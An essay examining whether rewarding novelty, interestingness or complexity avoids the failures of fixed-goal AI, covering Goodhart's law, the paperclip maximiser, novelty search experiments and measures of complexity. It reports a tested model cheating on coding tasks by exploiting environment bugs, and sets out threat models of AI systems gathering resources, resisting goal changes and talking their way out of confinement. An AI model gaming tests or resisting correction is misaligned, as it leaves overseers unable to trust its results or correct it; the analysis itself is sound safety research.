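# Can rewarding complexity or interestingness avoid the failures of fixed goals?

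## What goes wrong when a powerful system is given a fixed goal?

Several researchers have proposed that an AI should pursue complexity, novelty, learning or interestingness instead of a fixed goal such as producing a particular good. They are responding to a long-standing concern in AI safety that a capable system given a narrow goal may achieve it in ways that destroy things people care about. Whether the alternative is any better depends on exactly what goes wrong with a fixed goal.

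An *objective* is the function whose value engineers build or train a system to increase. It assigns a number to an outcome, such as a game position or a paragraph of text. Engineers can seldom write down what they really want in this form, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as clicks for a reader's satisfaction or passed tests for working software. *Over-optimisation* means raising a proxy so far that what it stands for stops improving or gets worse. The term rests on Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces to Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual pattern in language models, in which the score from a learned reward model may keep rising under stronger optimisation while people's real preference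 for the outputs levels off or drops.

### The paperclip example

The standard example is an imaginary superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where a superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field. Its programmers mean well but make a mistake in designing its goals, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the goal more exactly, using a value proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe.

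Most ways to make more paperclips are harmless. A factory buys a better machine or wastes less wire, and in these cases a higher count is a fair sign of a well-run business. The example concerns the one arrangement of the world in which the function takes its highest value, where everything that could become a paperclip already has. *Edge instantiation*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with a real proposal. Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the result would be a universe tiled with molecular smiley faces. A random pick from everything that counts as a smile might mildly surprise the designer, but the maximum is consistently strange because fitting in the most faces requires making each one as small as possible.

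*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small numerical example to show how a proxy can be reliable on typical outputs but wrong where its score is highest. A system can give three answers to a question. The proxy score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that answer C has a lot of.

| Answer | Share of ordinary outputs | True acceptability | Proxy score |
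|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks informative among ordinary outputs because A beats B on both proxy score and acceptability, and C rarely appears. Outputs drawn at random have an average acceptability of 0.74. If the system draws four outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the average rises to 0.84. If it draws a hundred and selects by the same proxy, it finds C about 87% of the time and the average falls to 0.47.

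Asking for fewer paperclips does not obviously help. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers an agent whose goal is to make 32 of them. After making them, it could use more resources to repeatedly check that all 32 meet the specification. Each check adds less than the last, but if using the resources has no downside for the agent and no other action scores higher, it has no reason to stop. In a similar example on Arbital, an agent filling a cauldron with four buckets of water builds extra agents to raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

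### Four failures

These stories combine several failures that can occur separately. The first is *divergence*, in which the proxy, at the extreme, stops tracking the value it stood for. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the proxy gap as the true objective minus the proxy reward. They explain that the gap tends to widen because strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. The proxy's scores for those outputs are extrapolations, and superficial marks of quality can dominate them.

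Divergence already causes problems for people who measure AI systems. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on its attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. In some of them, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task disallowed. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400), and counting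 them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

Passing a test was no longer good evidence that the model had solved the task. The case is limited evidence, though, because METR thinks prompts and the wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats. Its tests measured the model but did not train it, so they don't show what function, if any, the model was pursuing. OpenAI also had to approve the published account, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

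The next failure is *omission*, in which the system uses whatever the goal leaves out as a resource for achieving the goal. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argued that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this for a world with limited resources, in which people value several attributes but the proxy goal includes only some of them. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because lowering it further would free resources to increase an included one. In their example, the designers of a recommendation service value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity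 of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. As the system optimises the proxy, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls.

Sources differ on how general this tendency to extremes is. If Anyone Builds It's *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* points out that it is a theorem for a linear function over a region with flat sides, and claims only a similar tendency elsewhere. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* observes that Russell's claim is less obvious when the variables in the objective need only take plausible values. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme settings are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. The cauldron story weakens that last objection, because there uncertainty is the reason for building more agents.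 *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) raises a sounder reservation, warning against assuming that a trained agent will find the best policy for its reward. Optimisation pushes a system towards the maximum, but how far a particular system gets is an empirical question.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* argues that no short formula can specify a goal without omitting something that matters. It quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake. The list includes "adventure and novelty" alongside truth, friendship, freedom, peace and many more, and the items do not seem to reduce to one another. The Arbital entry cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce all human value to better compression of sensory information as a cautionary example. It also concedes that nobody can establish its thesis definitively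 without first settling what value is.

Writers on superintelligence worry most about entrenchment, in which the system gains reasons to acquire resources and resist change. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful. An agent can turn matter and energy into faster computers, backup copies and defences, so it has a use for them whatever its final goal. Bostrom notes that human beings are physical resources and possibly threats. Advanced technology also makes expansion much easier, since launching a single self-copying space probe could begin the colonisation of a large part of the observable universe. Similar reasoning gives the agent grounds to stay in operation and to prevent people from altering its goal.

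Bostrom notes that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks easy ways to acquire resources or competes with equally powerful agents. Even when agents with different goals share some reasons for acting, their particular actions may be hard to predict. But the argument does not depend on what the final goal is, so an agent that sought complexity or novelty in the world would have the same reasons to gather resources, unless something in its goal or situation cancelled them.

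*Misdirection* is a different kind of failure, in which pursuing the goal keeps the system from reaching it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call an objective deceptive when following it leads a search into dead ends. Their example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when the victim pulls and loosens only when the victim pushes the fingers together. A score based on the distance between the fingers would reward pulling them apart.

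### Three kinds of objective

A *fixed target* is an objective met by one specified outcome or quantity, such as a number of paperclips. Proposals to reward novelty or learning usually use a *moving-reward objective* instead. Its formula stays the same, but the reward depends on what the system has already seen or learned, so repetition stops earning reward. In a third kind of objective, the formula itself changes.

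A reward that changes over time does not by itself avoid the problem, because the total reward can still be a fixed function of the system's whole history, with a maximum like any other fixed goal. Suppose a system looks at one of four pictures on each turn, and earns 1 the first time it sees a picture, 1/√2 (about 0.71) the second time, 1/√3 (about 0.58) the third time, and so on. Over eight turns, looking at a single picture earns a total of 4.37, while looking at each picture twice earns 6.83, the highest possible total. The reward for a picture changes as the system looks at it, but there are only 65,536 possible sequences of eight looks, and a person could write down the total for every one of them before the system starts.

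The reward in this example comes from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), which proves that such a maximum exists in a test problem built around an alarm. For any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that attains it skips an initial inspection. A bonus for rarely seen observations can therefore favour one definite behaviour, which may omit an inspection the designer wanted.

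*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer and Romoff, 2023) puts the same fact to practical use. Rewards based on visit counts appear to a learning agent to change over time. Adding a record such as the counts to the agent's description of its situation makes the reward a fixed function, and the agent learns better. So a changing reward may have its maximum at something more varied than a heap of paperclips, but divergence, omission and entrenchment remain possible until someone has checked where the maximum lies.

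Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study an objective that changes. In their model, a person replaces the proxy at regular intervals, based on how the system has allocated resources so far. In theory, this can produce value where a single permanent proxy would lose it. But if a written rule settles every replacement in advance, the rule and its formulas together make up one larger fixed function, and the picture example applies again. A changing formula differs in substance from a fixed one only when the changes add something the original did not contain, such as people's judgement of the errors they have just seen.

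### Search rules and agent goals

The same formula can be used as a *search rule* or as an *agent goal*. A search rule decides which candidates to keep and vary in a process that people can stop and select from. Lehman and Stanley used novelty this way. Their program bred controllers for simulated robots in a maze and favoured those that behaved differently from earlier ones. A controller that did something new but useless used up a little computing time. An agent goal is what a system pursues by acting in the world, and the outcomes it favours happen without anyone choosing among them first. Bostrom had this second role in mind when he wrote that a general superintelligence could make its own plans, and that it might be better to think of it as an autonomous agent than as a tool.

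The four failures affect the two roles differently. Misdirection mainly affects search. Entrenchment requires a system that plans and acts, so a list of ranked candidates cannot become entrenched. Divergence and omission can also spoil a search, but a person can discard the bad result. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, some by exploiting loopholes and others by making real discoveries. They argue that scientists can use this inventiveness by filtering unexpected outputs for hypotheses and designs worth testing.

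That protection depends on the filter, which is weaker when candidates take effect before anyone has examined them or when there are too many to examine. It is weaker still when the candidates are capable agents. Bostrom thought that even a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its keepers to release it.

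## Why might searching without a target work better?

The case for searching without a target began with the observation that a target can misdirect a search. Lehman and Stanley worked in evolutionary computation, in which a program breeds solutions over many generations. It scores each candidate, copies the best ones with small random changes, and then scores the copies. The score, called fitness, normally measures how close a candidate is to the goal.

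A score tends to be deceptive when the steps that lead to the goal, which Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones, do not resemble the goal. Suppose the goal is for a two-legged robot to walk. At first every controller makes the robot fall over, so a score for distance travelled favours whichever one falls furthest. Walking requires the legs to move rhythmically, but an early controller that moves them this way and topples straight away gets a low score. The program discards it, even though walking could have developed from it.

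Engineers sometimes get round this by scoring a series of easier tasks in turn, but to choose the tasks they have to know the stepping stones in advance. The more ambitious the goal, the less likely anyone is to know them. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the goal and rewards a candidate for doing something that earlier candidates have not done, so a robot that falls in a new way scores well. Once the program has found a few ways to fall, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

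### How novelty search works

The experimenter first defines a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the place where the robot stopped. Many different controllers bring the robot to the same place and count as one behaviour, so the program has far fewer behaviours to explore than controllers.

The program tests a new candidate and compares its description with those of the current population and of an *archive*, a permanent store of earlier candidates that were unusually new when they appeared. The candidate's score is its average distance from its nearest neighbours:

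ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours closest to it, and the experimenter chooses k. If the score is above a set threshold, the candidate enters the archive. The program breeds the next generation from the highest scorers and repeats the process.

For example, suppose robots are moving along a straight corridor, k is 2, and earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres from the start. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.5. One that stops at 9 metres scores 6.5, the average of its distances from the robots at 2 and 3 metres. Once other robots have stopped at 8.5 and 9 metres, another that stops at 9 scores only 0.25. In novelty search, the reward for the same behaviour therefore changes as the search goes on.

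The order in which behaviours appear also matters. NEAT, the program Lehman and Stanley used to breed their controllers, starts with small neural networks and gradually adds connections, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones. In reading notes on a later book by the same two authors, Matuschak describes robots in a maze that crash into walls until they have crashed into all of them. After that, a robot has to avoid crashing to do something new.

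### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots that had a fixed time to get through a maze. Each robot had six sensors for nearby obstacles and four that showed the direction of the goal. Goal-directed search scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal, measured in a straight line. Novelty search scored it by how far it finished from where other robots had stopped. The two programs otherwise had the same settings, and a third version selected candidates at random. Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal, and the hard one also required robots to pass through areas much farther from the goal.

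| Maze | Novelty search: runs solved | Goal-directed search: runs solved | Random selection: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 controller tests, and goal-directed search needed 56,334. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Both methods nearly always failed when Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard maze. Robots could then reach new places by wandering into the empty space outside, which didn't help them get through the maze.

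The results show that a sensible-looking score can be useless, but they don't show how often this happens. Lehman and Stanley chose deceptive mazes, and they warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" in general. A score based on the remaining distance along the corridors would have avoided the dead ends, but nobody could write one without already knowing the way through.

Lehman and Stanley also tried the walking problem, a standard test that other researchers had found difficult. Over 50 runs, robots using controllers from novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 simulated seconds, against 2.88 metres for goal-directed search. The best novelty search controller reached 13.7 metres, and the best from goal-directed search reached 6.8 metres. The comparison is slightly uneven, because novelty search used the robot's position at every second, while the fitness score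 for goal-directed search used only the total distance. Lehman and Stanley reply that adding the extra positions to the fitness score would have biased it towards a particular style of walking.

In the Picbreeder project, people bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper on novelty search, describes a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Stanley took Picbreeder pictures and made each one the target of an evolutionary program. The program could not reproduce them at the same level of sophistication, and Woolley and Stanley concluded that having an objective pulls a search away from more interesting results. But people had used their own taste at every step to breed the original pictures, so the experiment does not separate the effect of dropping the target from the effect of human judgement.

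### Who decides what counts as new?

Novelty search has no target, but someone still has to decide which differences in behavior matter. In a maze, the place where a robot stops is a good description of its behavior because the goal is also a place. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the program treated robots in different parts of the maze as identical, and it solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Dividing the maze into 16 squares and treating robots that stopped in the same square as identical made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. A much longer description, with 400 numbers recording the robot's position at 200 moments, made no significant difference.

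Novelty search can still work in a large space of behaviours, at least in an enclosed maze where every number in the description of a behaviour is a position. Later work found that it had more difficulty when the description included things unrelated to the task. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) compared two descriptions in a task with a charging station. With four loosely related features, the program explored a wide variety of combinations of energy, movement and distance from the station, but it performed relatively poorly. With two features directly related to the fitness score, which restored part of the guidance a target would have given, it found significantly more good controllers.

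*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) deals with the same difficulty openly, by adding a fitness score to the novelty score. Lehman and Stanley had already suggested using novelty search to find approximate solutions and a conventional objective to improve them. They cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's 2009 replication of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest but novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones.

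Long descriptions also make novelty harder to measure. *BR-NS* (2021) points out that as the number of dimensions grows, the distances to a point's nearest and furthest neighbours become almost equal for many distributions of points. The average distance to a behaviour's nearest few neighbours is then a poor measure of how unusual it is. The same paper introduces ways to measure how much novelty-based programs tend to cycle back to behaviours they have already produced.

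There is also no neutral way to choose the best description. *Agent Spaces* (2021) explains that researchers could compare two descriptions by the diversity of the behaviours each one produces, but measuring diversity requires a description too. They could instead check which one produces better agents, but that brings back the objectives they set out to abandon. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) notes that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and combines it with selection led by people.

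### The wider claim

In 2015 Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to human achievement in a popular book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. According to Matuschak's notes, they accept that objectives work for modest goals, where the next step is visible, but argue that ambitious goals are different because people almost never invent the prerequisites of a major invention with that invention in mind. In a 2022 SuperDataScience interview, *Open-Ended A.I*, Stanley gives the example of trying to reach the moon by climbing a mountain. The climber gets higher for a while and can celebrate at the top, but is no closer to finding a way to the moon.

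Stanley recommends following what seems interesting. He says this differs from acting at random because a person's sense of what is interesting draws on a lifetime of experience and on what evolution has built into them. People who search this way improve their chances of finding something valuable, but they must give up control of where they end up and cannot make any particular discovery likely. This part of the argument is harder to test than the maze results, since people remember the inventions that came from following an interest and forget the interests that led nowhere.

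Dharna and colleagues, who include Lehman, applied the argument to AI safety in 2026. When a system exploits one proxy, its developers can add an automated defence, but the defence also relies on a proxy, which the system may exploit in turn. The researchers think this suggests that better proxies may not be the solution. They also suggest that strictly pursuing any predefined objective, even a carefully specified one, may prevent the exploration that leads to unexpected capabilities. They want systems that can exceed people's expectations "without escaping our intentions", but leave open how to build them.

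### From search to safety

The argument confuses two problems that need different solutions. In the maze, the score had the right maximum, because a robot at zero distance from the goal had done exactly what the researchers wanted, but following the score did not get it there. With the paperclip maximiser, reaching the maximum score would itself be a disaster. A search method that gets past dead ends helps the robot, but it would help a system with a badly chosen goal just as much. Dead ends may be part of what keeps such a system, while it is still weak, from reaching a harmful maximum.

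Dropping the target therefore addresses misdirection but not divergence, omission or entrenchment. Divergence appeared in the maze with the missing walls, where robots earned high novelty scores for wandering outside. Methods that look for diversity can also exploit a badly specified task. Dharna and colleagues recount that one such method, MAP-Elites, produced a six-legged robot that moved upside down without using its feet. But MAP-Elites keeps the best performer of each type, so this example does not isolate the effect of rewarding variety.

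A behaviour description leaves things out, just as a goal does. Lehman and Stanley's maze description recorded where a robot stopped but not how it got there, so a controller that scraped along a wall could score as well as one that avoided it. This was harmless in simulation, but with a physical robot, a search that learns to avoid walls by first hitting them would be expensive. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) proposes a test of whether researchers can prevent such collisions. A program must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

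Entrenchment could not arise in the maze, where novelty was only a search rule. The researchers also kept the original goal, because the program had to check each robot against it to determine when to stop. The check was simple, since any robot that finished within five units of the goal had solved the maze. Checking whether an AI system is honest would be much harder, and developers would probably have to use another proxy. If they searched without a target through a huge number of new candidates but kept whichever scored highest on that proxy, they would be over-optimising again.

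Stanley told SuperDataScience that giving a system an imperative to seek novelty raises safety issues, and that its safety will depend on the constraints people place on it. In natural evolution, his main example of an open-ended process, organisms must meet the demanding constraint of being able to reproduce. In his view, tighter constraints can make a system safer but leave less room for creativity, and people have to decide how much risk they will tolerate. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) likewise lists the trade-off between creativity and control among the main risks of such systems, along with their unpredictable output.

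Control may even be harder without a target. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what an experimenter wants from the incentives that drive the search. In ordinary machine learning, the incentive usually matches the aim directly, such as rewarding accuracy to get an accurate classifier. In open-ended search, the incentive is often a guess about which conditions will lead to something good, so the experimenter is more like a regulator trying to influence an economy. They find mixed evidence on how well people can steer such processes. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without affecting the pest.

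### The argument from the absence of an end state

Defenders have a more direct reply to the paperclip story. In a debate about AI risk with Liron Shapira, transcribed in *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates a review*, Stanley describes open-endedness as a process that has no explicit objective and makes decisions according to what would be interesting. If that is right, such a system has less reason to convert everything into one thing. A paperclip maximiser values each additional paperclip as much as the last, whereas a system rewarded only for new things gains almost nothing from a second copy and is not working towards any final arrangement of the world.

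The reply is right about copies. In the corridor example, a robot that stopped where another had already stopped earned very little. It is less clear that such a system has no objective, even though it lacks a fixed target. Stanley acknowledges that some people call open-endedness its own objective, and Lehman and Stanley write that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty".

A search without a target can also produce agents that have goals. If the candidates can learn, they may acquire aims that differ from the incentives that shaped them. Ecoffet and colleagues give humans as an example. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, but people use birth control and devote themselves to art or justice. The researchers see some hope in this, because nearly everything of moral worth in human life seems to depend on people having gone beyond what evolution selected them for. They contrast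 humans with the paperclip maximiser, which could understand that its goal is trivial and would pursue it anyway.

The same example should also worry anyone trying to control the process, because the search produced agents that its incentives no longer govern. Ecoffet and colleagues say safety may depend on whether agents produced by open-ended search would share human values or recognise the moral worth of humans, which they treat as an open question. The answer may depend partly on whether there are objective moral truths that such agents could discover by reasoning.

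The reply is weakest when novelty becomes an agent's goal. Bostrom's argument about acquiring resources still applies, and a system with no end state will never have made enough new things. The new things may not be worth having, either. Lehman and Stanley point out that novelty search could continue in a maze long after a robot had reached the goal, producing controllers that stop in slightly different places. Each would count as new, although a person watching would see only another robot stopping somewhere in the maze. A powerful agent with a similar measure that counted differences in length could fill the world with paperclips of slightly different lengths.

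## What scores highest on each measure of complexity?

Complexity is supposed to be a property of the thing itself, unlike novelty, which depends on what came before. An AI rewarded for complexity would seem to have no reason to cover a planet in identical paperclips, because such a planet has a short description, but this depends on how complexity is measured. Researchers have defined it in several incompatible ways, and some definitions give the highest score to noise.

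Three strings, each a million binary digits long, show how the measures differ. One is all zeros. Another gives the results of a million fair coin tosses. The last is the second million binary digits of π, which a short program can print. Bennett (1994) compared strings of all three kinds in *Complexity in the Universe*. The π digits stand for anything produced by a short but slow program. A modern computer needs only seconds to compute them, but other programs just as short can run for centuries.

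### Entropy and shortest descriptions

*Shannon entropy* measures how unpredictable a source is. If a source produces the string x with probability P(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂ [1/P(x)]

A million coin tosses can come out in 2^1,000,000 equally likely ways, so their entropy is a million bits. A machine that always prints zeros has an entropy of 0, and so does one that always prints the same digits of π.

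Entropy describes the source and says little about any single string. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that a fair coin is exactly as likely to produce an unbroken run of ones as any particular jumble. *Kolmogorov complexity* does distinguish the two, because it is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

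Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. The Python instruction print("0"*10**6) outputs the million zeros and has 16 characters, or 128 bits. A program for the π digits is longer, but a few thousand bits are enough. The coin flips almost certainly have no short program. The chance that any program for them is even 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself is less than one in a million.

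A different programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant. When an audience member asked Bennett about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H", he replied that even this perverse choice would shift the scores by no more than the amount of information in the genome.

Kolmogorov complexity and entropy usually agree closely. If a source is simple to describe, the average Kolmogorov complexity of its outputs is close to its entropy. Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, says that ordinary entropy accurately estimates algorithmic entropy for large physical systems. Both measures rank the coin flips highest, and Bennett concludes that Kolmogorov complexity is really a measure of randomness.

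### Logical depth

Bennett's own proposal was *logical depth*, which counts running time instead of length. He treats the shortest program for an object as the most plausible explanation of how it arose, so the time that program takes to run indicates how long a history the object must have had. A simple version of the definition is

depth(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

The allowance of s bits lets in programs that are nearly the shortest. Without it, a program one bit shorter than its rivals but a billion times slower would fix the depth by itself. Bennett's 1994 definition handles this with probabilities. Suppose someone feeds the computer random programs. P(x) is the chance that it outputs x and halts, and Pₜ(x) is the chance that it does so within t steps. The string is t deep with b bits of confidence if

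Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

With b = 20, the quick ways of producing x make up less than a millionth of the total chance.

The zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. The coin flips are shallow too, since their shortest program contains the whole string and copies it out. The π digits may be deep, because no known program for them is both short and fast. Bennett adds that nobody has proved such a program impossible.

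In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber use a curve that gives, for each time limit r, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within r steps. For the zeros, this length falls to about a hundred bits almost immediately. For the coin flips, it stays near a million bits however large r becomes. For the π digits, it should stay near a million until r is large enough to compute them, then drop to a few thousand. A string is deep if its curve still has a large drop when r is very large.

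### Structure without the noise

Other researchers keep length as the measure but try to count only the regular part of an object. *Sophistication* does this by splitting the description in two. One part describes a set S to which x belongs, and the other picks x out of the set. If x is a typical member of S, picking it out takes about log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members, and those bits are noise. Finzi and colleagues give a basic version, in which K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it has S as an input:

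sophistication(x) = min { K(S) : K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c }

The constant c sets how typical x has to be. For the coin flips, S can be the set of all million-digit strings, which takes only a few words to describe. For each of the other two strings, S can be the set containing only that string, and its description is no longer than the string's own short program. All three strings therefore have low sophistication.

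Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's *effective complexity* follows the same plan with probabilities. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, compare it to a scientist looking for a theory of some data. A theory Q assigns a probability to each possible string. A good theory makes the observed string a typical outcome, and is neither longer nor vaguer than it has to be:

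effective complexity(x) = min { K(Q) : x is typical of Q, and K(Q) + H(Q) ≤ K(x) + Δ }

Ay and colleagues prove that random strings have low effective complexity, as Gell-Mann and Lloyd intended, and that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length.

### Structure for an observer with limited computation

Sophistication is defined for an observer who can run any program for as long as it takes. Finzi and colleagues argue that this misses much of what real observers learn. The rules of chess and the procedure by which the AI system AlphaZero taught itself the game both fit into a short program, yet the trained system holds megabytes of knowledge about how to play. An observer with unlimited time could regenerate all of that knowledge from the short program, and so would count it as almost nothing.

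Their alternative is *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity. Suppose the observer can afford T steps of computation. Among all the models that can assign probabilities to the data X within T steps, the observer picks the model P* with the smallest value of

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

Here |P| is the length of the model, and E[…] is the average number of bits needed to record the data given the model. Epiplexity is |P*|, the length of the chosen model. The remaining bits are the *time-bounded entropy*, which covers everything that looks random to this observer.

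As far as anyone knows, an observer without enough time to compute π can do no better than model its digits as coin flips, and that model is very short. An observer with enough time uses the program for π, which is also short. The epiplexity is therefore low in both cases, even though the time-bounded entropy falls from a million bits for the first observer to nearly zero for the second.

The researchers showed what does score highly using cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours'. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the patterns repeat, and the models soon learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30 the outcome looked random, and the models made no progress. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in partly predictable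 ways. The models kept improving slowly on it, and the epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short, so a small change to a program can determine whether it produces repetition, noise or structure.

Finzi and colleagues estimate the epiplexity of large datasets from how far and for how long a neural network's prediction error falls during training. In their comparison, text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games. Images had the least, with over 99% of their information counted as random. The estimates are rough. The quicker of their two methods usually gives values several times higher than the more rigorous one, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

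| Measure | Million zeros | Million coin flips | Second million digits of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy of the source | 0 | 1,000,000 bits | 0 |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Around 100 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | A few thousand bits at most |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | Possibly high, but unproven |
| Sophistication or effective complexity | Low | Low | Low |
| Epiplexity | Low | Low | Low |
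| Size after ordinary file compression | A few thousand bits at most | About 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits |

### Why nobody can calculate the exact scores

The last row of the table is there because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. If a short program could, another short program could use it to go through all possible strings in order and print the first one whose Kolmogorov complexity is over a million bits. But that second program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string having that complexity.

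Running every program shorter than a string can't reliably reveal the shortest one that prints it, because some programs never stop and no general test can distinguish those from programs that are merely slow. People can show that a string is simple by finding a short program for it, but they can't in general show that it is complex. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any given system of mathematical proof has a ceiling, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string's Kolmogorov complexity is above it. The same ceiling applies to sophistication, so nobody can prove that a particular string is highly sophisticated, although such strings exist.

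In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett explains that a deep object can be proved deep with an exponential amount of work, but a shallow one can't be proved shallow. Epiplexity avoids never-ending programs by setting a time limit, but searching every possible model would still take far too long, so its inventors train neural networks instead.

In practice, people often estimate Kolmogorov complexity with a file compressor. The compressed file and the program that unpacks it together form one description of the original, so their combined size is an upper limit on the original's Kolmogorov complexity. Compressors look for repeated passages and for symbols that occur unusually often. They shrink the zeros to almost nothing but leave the coin flips and the π digits as they are, so they overestimate the Kolmogorov complexity of the π digits by a factor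 of hundreds.

A *pseudo-random generator* makes this error easy to produce on purpose. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no reasonably fast test can tell from coin flips. Jax, a software library for machine learning, produces its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Anyone who knows the seed can write a few lines of code that reproduce the entire output, but a compressor cannot shorten that output. An AI rewarded for the size of a compressed file could earn nearly the highest possible score with such a program while the file's true Kolmogorov complexity hardly rose, which is another case of divergence.

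Compressors can also make an object seem shallower than it is. Zenil Chavez's thesis uses both Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth to classify images. One practical estimate of depth is the time a compressed file takes to unpack. By this estimate the digits of π would seem shallow, because the compressor never found the slow program that generates them and the file would unpack at once.

Epiplexity handles this kind of data better. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to reasonably fast computation, the output of a good pseudo-random generator has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. Their proof assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

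### Which worlds would score highest?

For a fixed amount of matter, energy and space, entropy is highest at thermal equilibrium, when everything has mixed and reached the same temperature. Nineteenth-century physicists called this state heat death, and it contains no people. A living body has less entropy than a gas made from the same atoms, because its atoms have to stay in particular arrangements. Maximizing Kolmogorov complexity leads to much the same world, because the two measures agree closely in large physical systems.

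An AI scored only on the complexity of its own records could leave people's bodies alone and fill its disks with random bits. But a file's Kolmogorov complexity can barely exceed its length, so once the disks were full, the AI could raise its score only by adding storage. Paperclips could serve as storage if a machine cut each one to a random length, because the list of lengths would have no short description.

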